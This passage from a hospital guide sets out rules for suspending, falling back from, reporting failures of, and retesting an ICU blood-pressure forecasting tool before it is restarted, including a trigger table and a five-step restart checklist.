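The hospital should write its suspension rules before launch, when nobody has to defend a tool already in use. The limits below are examples, some from the pass criteria for the silent test.

| Trigger | Action |
|---|---|
| A wrong unit, a frozen signal or a mislabelled patient | The nurse in charge hides the forecasts for the affected beds at once |
| More than 1% of forecasts arrive over a minute late in a day | IT investigates the same day and hides the forecasts if the delay continues |
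| The weekly miss rate passes 9.6% | The analyst checks the data within one working day; the ICU director suspends the forecasts if the fault is real |
| Coverage is clearly below 90% in patients with falling pressure | The ICU director suspends forecasts for these patients |
| More than three alerts per patient-day for a week | The nurse manager can silence the alerts while the committee reviews the threshold |
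| Staff repeatedly start drugs because of a forecast alone | The ICU director returns the software to silent running |
| The forecast may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The ICU director suspends it throughout the hospital the same day |

The nurse in charge needs the authority to hide the forecasts at any hour without calling a committee, and restarting them should be harder than hiding them. Easy suspension may remove a useful tool because of a harmless fluctuation, so only clear faults and possible serious harm should lead to immediate suspension.

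When a model fails, there will not always be a usable update to replace it. In one test of the AEGIS system, Afdideh and colleagues deliberately corrupted a large batch of sepsis data. The system rejected the retrained model because its sensitivity fell to 43%, but the model already in use also failed on that batch. The earlier version may be a good fallback if an update caused the problem, but if the patients or the equipment have changed, the only safe choice is to switch the forecasts off.

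When forecasts are switched off, staff go back to ordinary monitoring. This works only if the normal blood pressure alarms have stayed on and nurses have kept up their usual checks. The screen should show that forecasts are off and when they stopped. A unit could practise this change twice a year.

During a suspension, the software should keep running without showing its output to staff, unless it is disrupting other systems. This gives the hospital the evidence it needs to find the fault and some records of care that no alert has influenced.

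Before anyone repairs anything, the safety lead should save the forecasts, inputs, software version and staff notes. The safety lead should then tell the maker, because other hospitals with the same software may have the same fault without knowing it. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. They can report less serious problems voluntarily, including to ECRI. In August 2026, ECRI announced that it had expanded its reporting network to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care.

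Before restarting the forecasts, the hospital should complete these tests:

1. Find the cause, and reproduce the failure with the saved data.
2. Run the repaired software on the same data and confirm that the failure has gone.
3. Repeat the silent test on live patients with the original pass criteria. To measure coverage to within two percentage points, the hospital needs about 460 independent forecasts, or a little over two weeks at 200 a week.
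4. Check coverage and alerts separately in the patients affected by the fault, and extend the test if there are too few of them.
5. If the maker has changed the model, get written confirmation that the change falls within its PCCP or that FDA has cleared it.

The ICU director then signs off on the restart, and staff on every shift hear what went wrong and what has changed. For the first month, the analyst reviews coverage and alerts every day.
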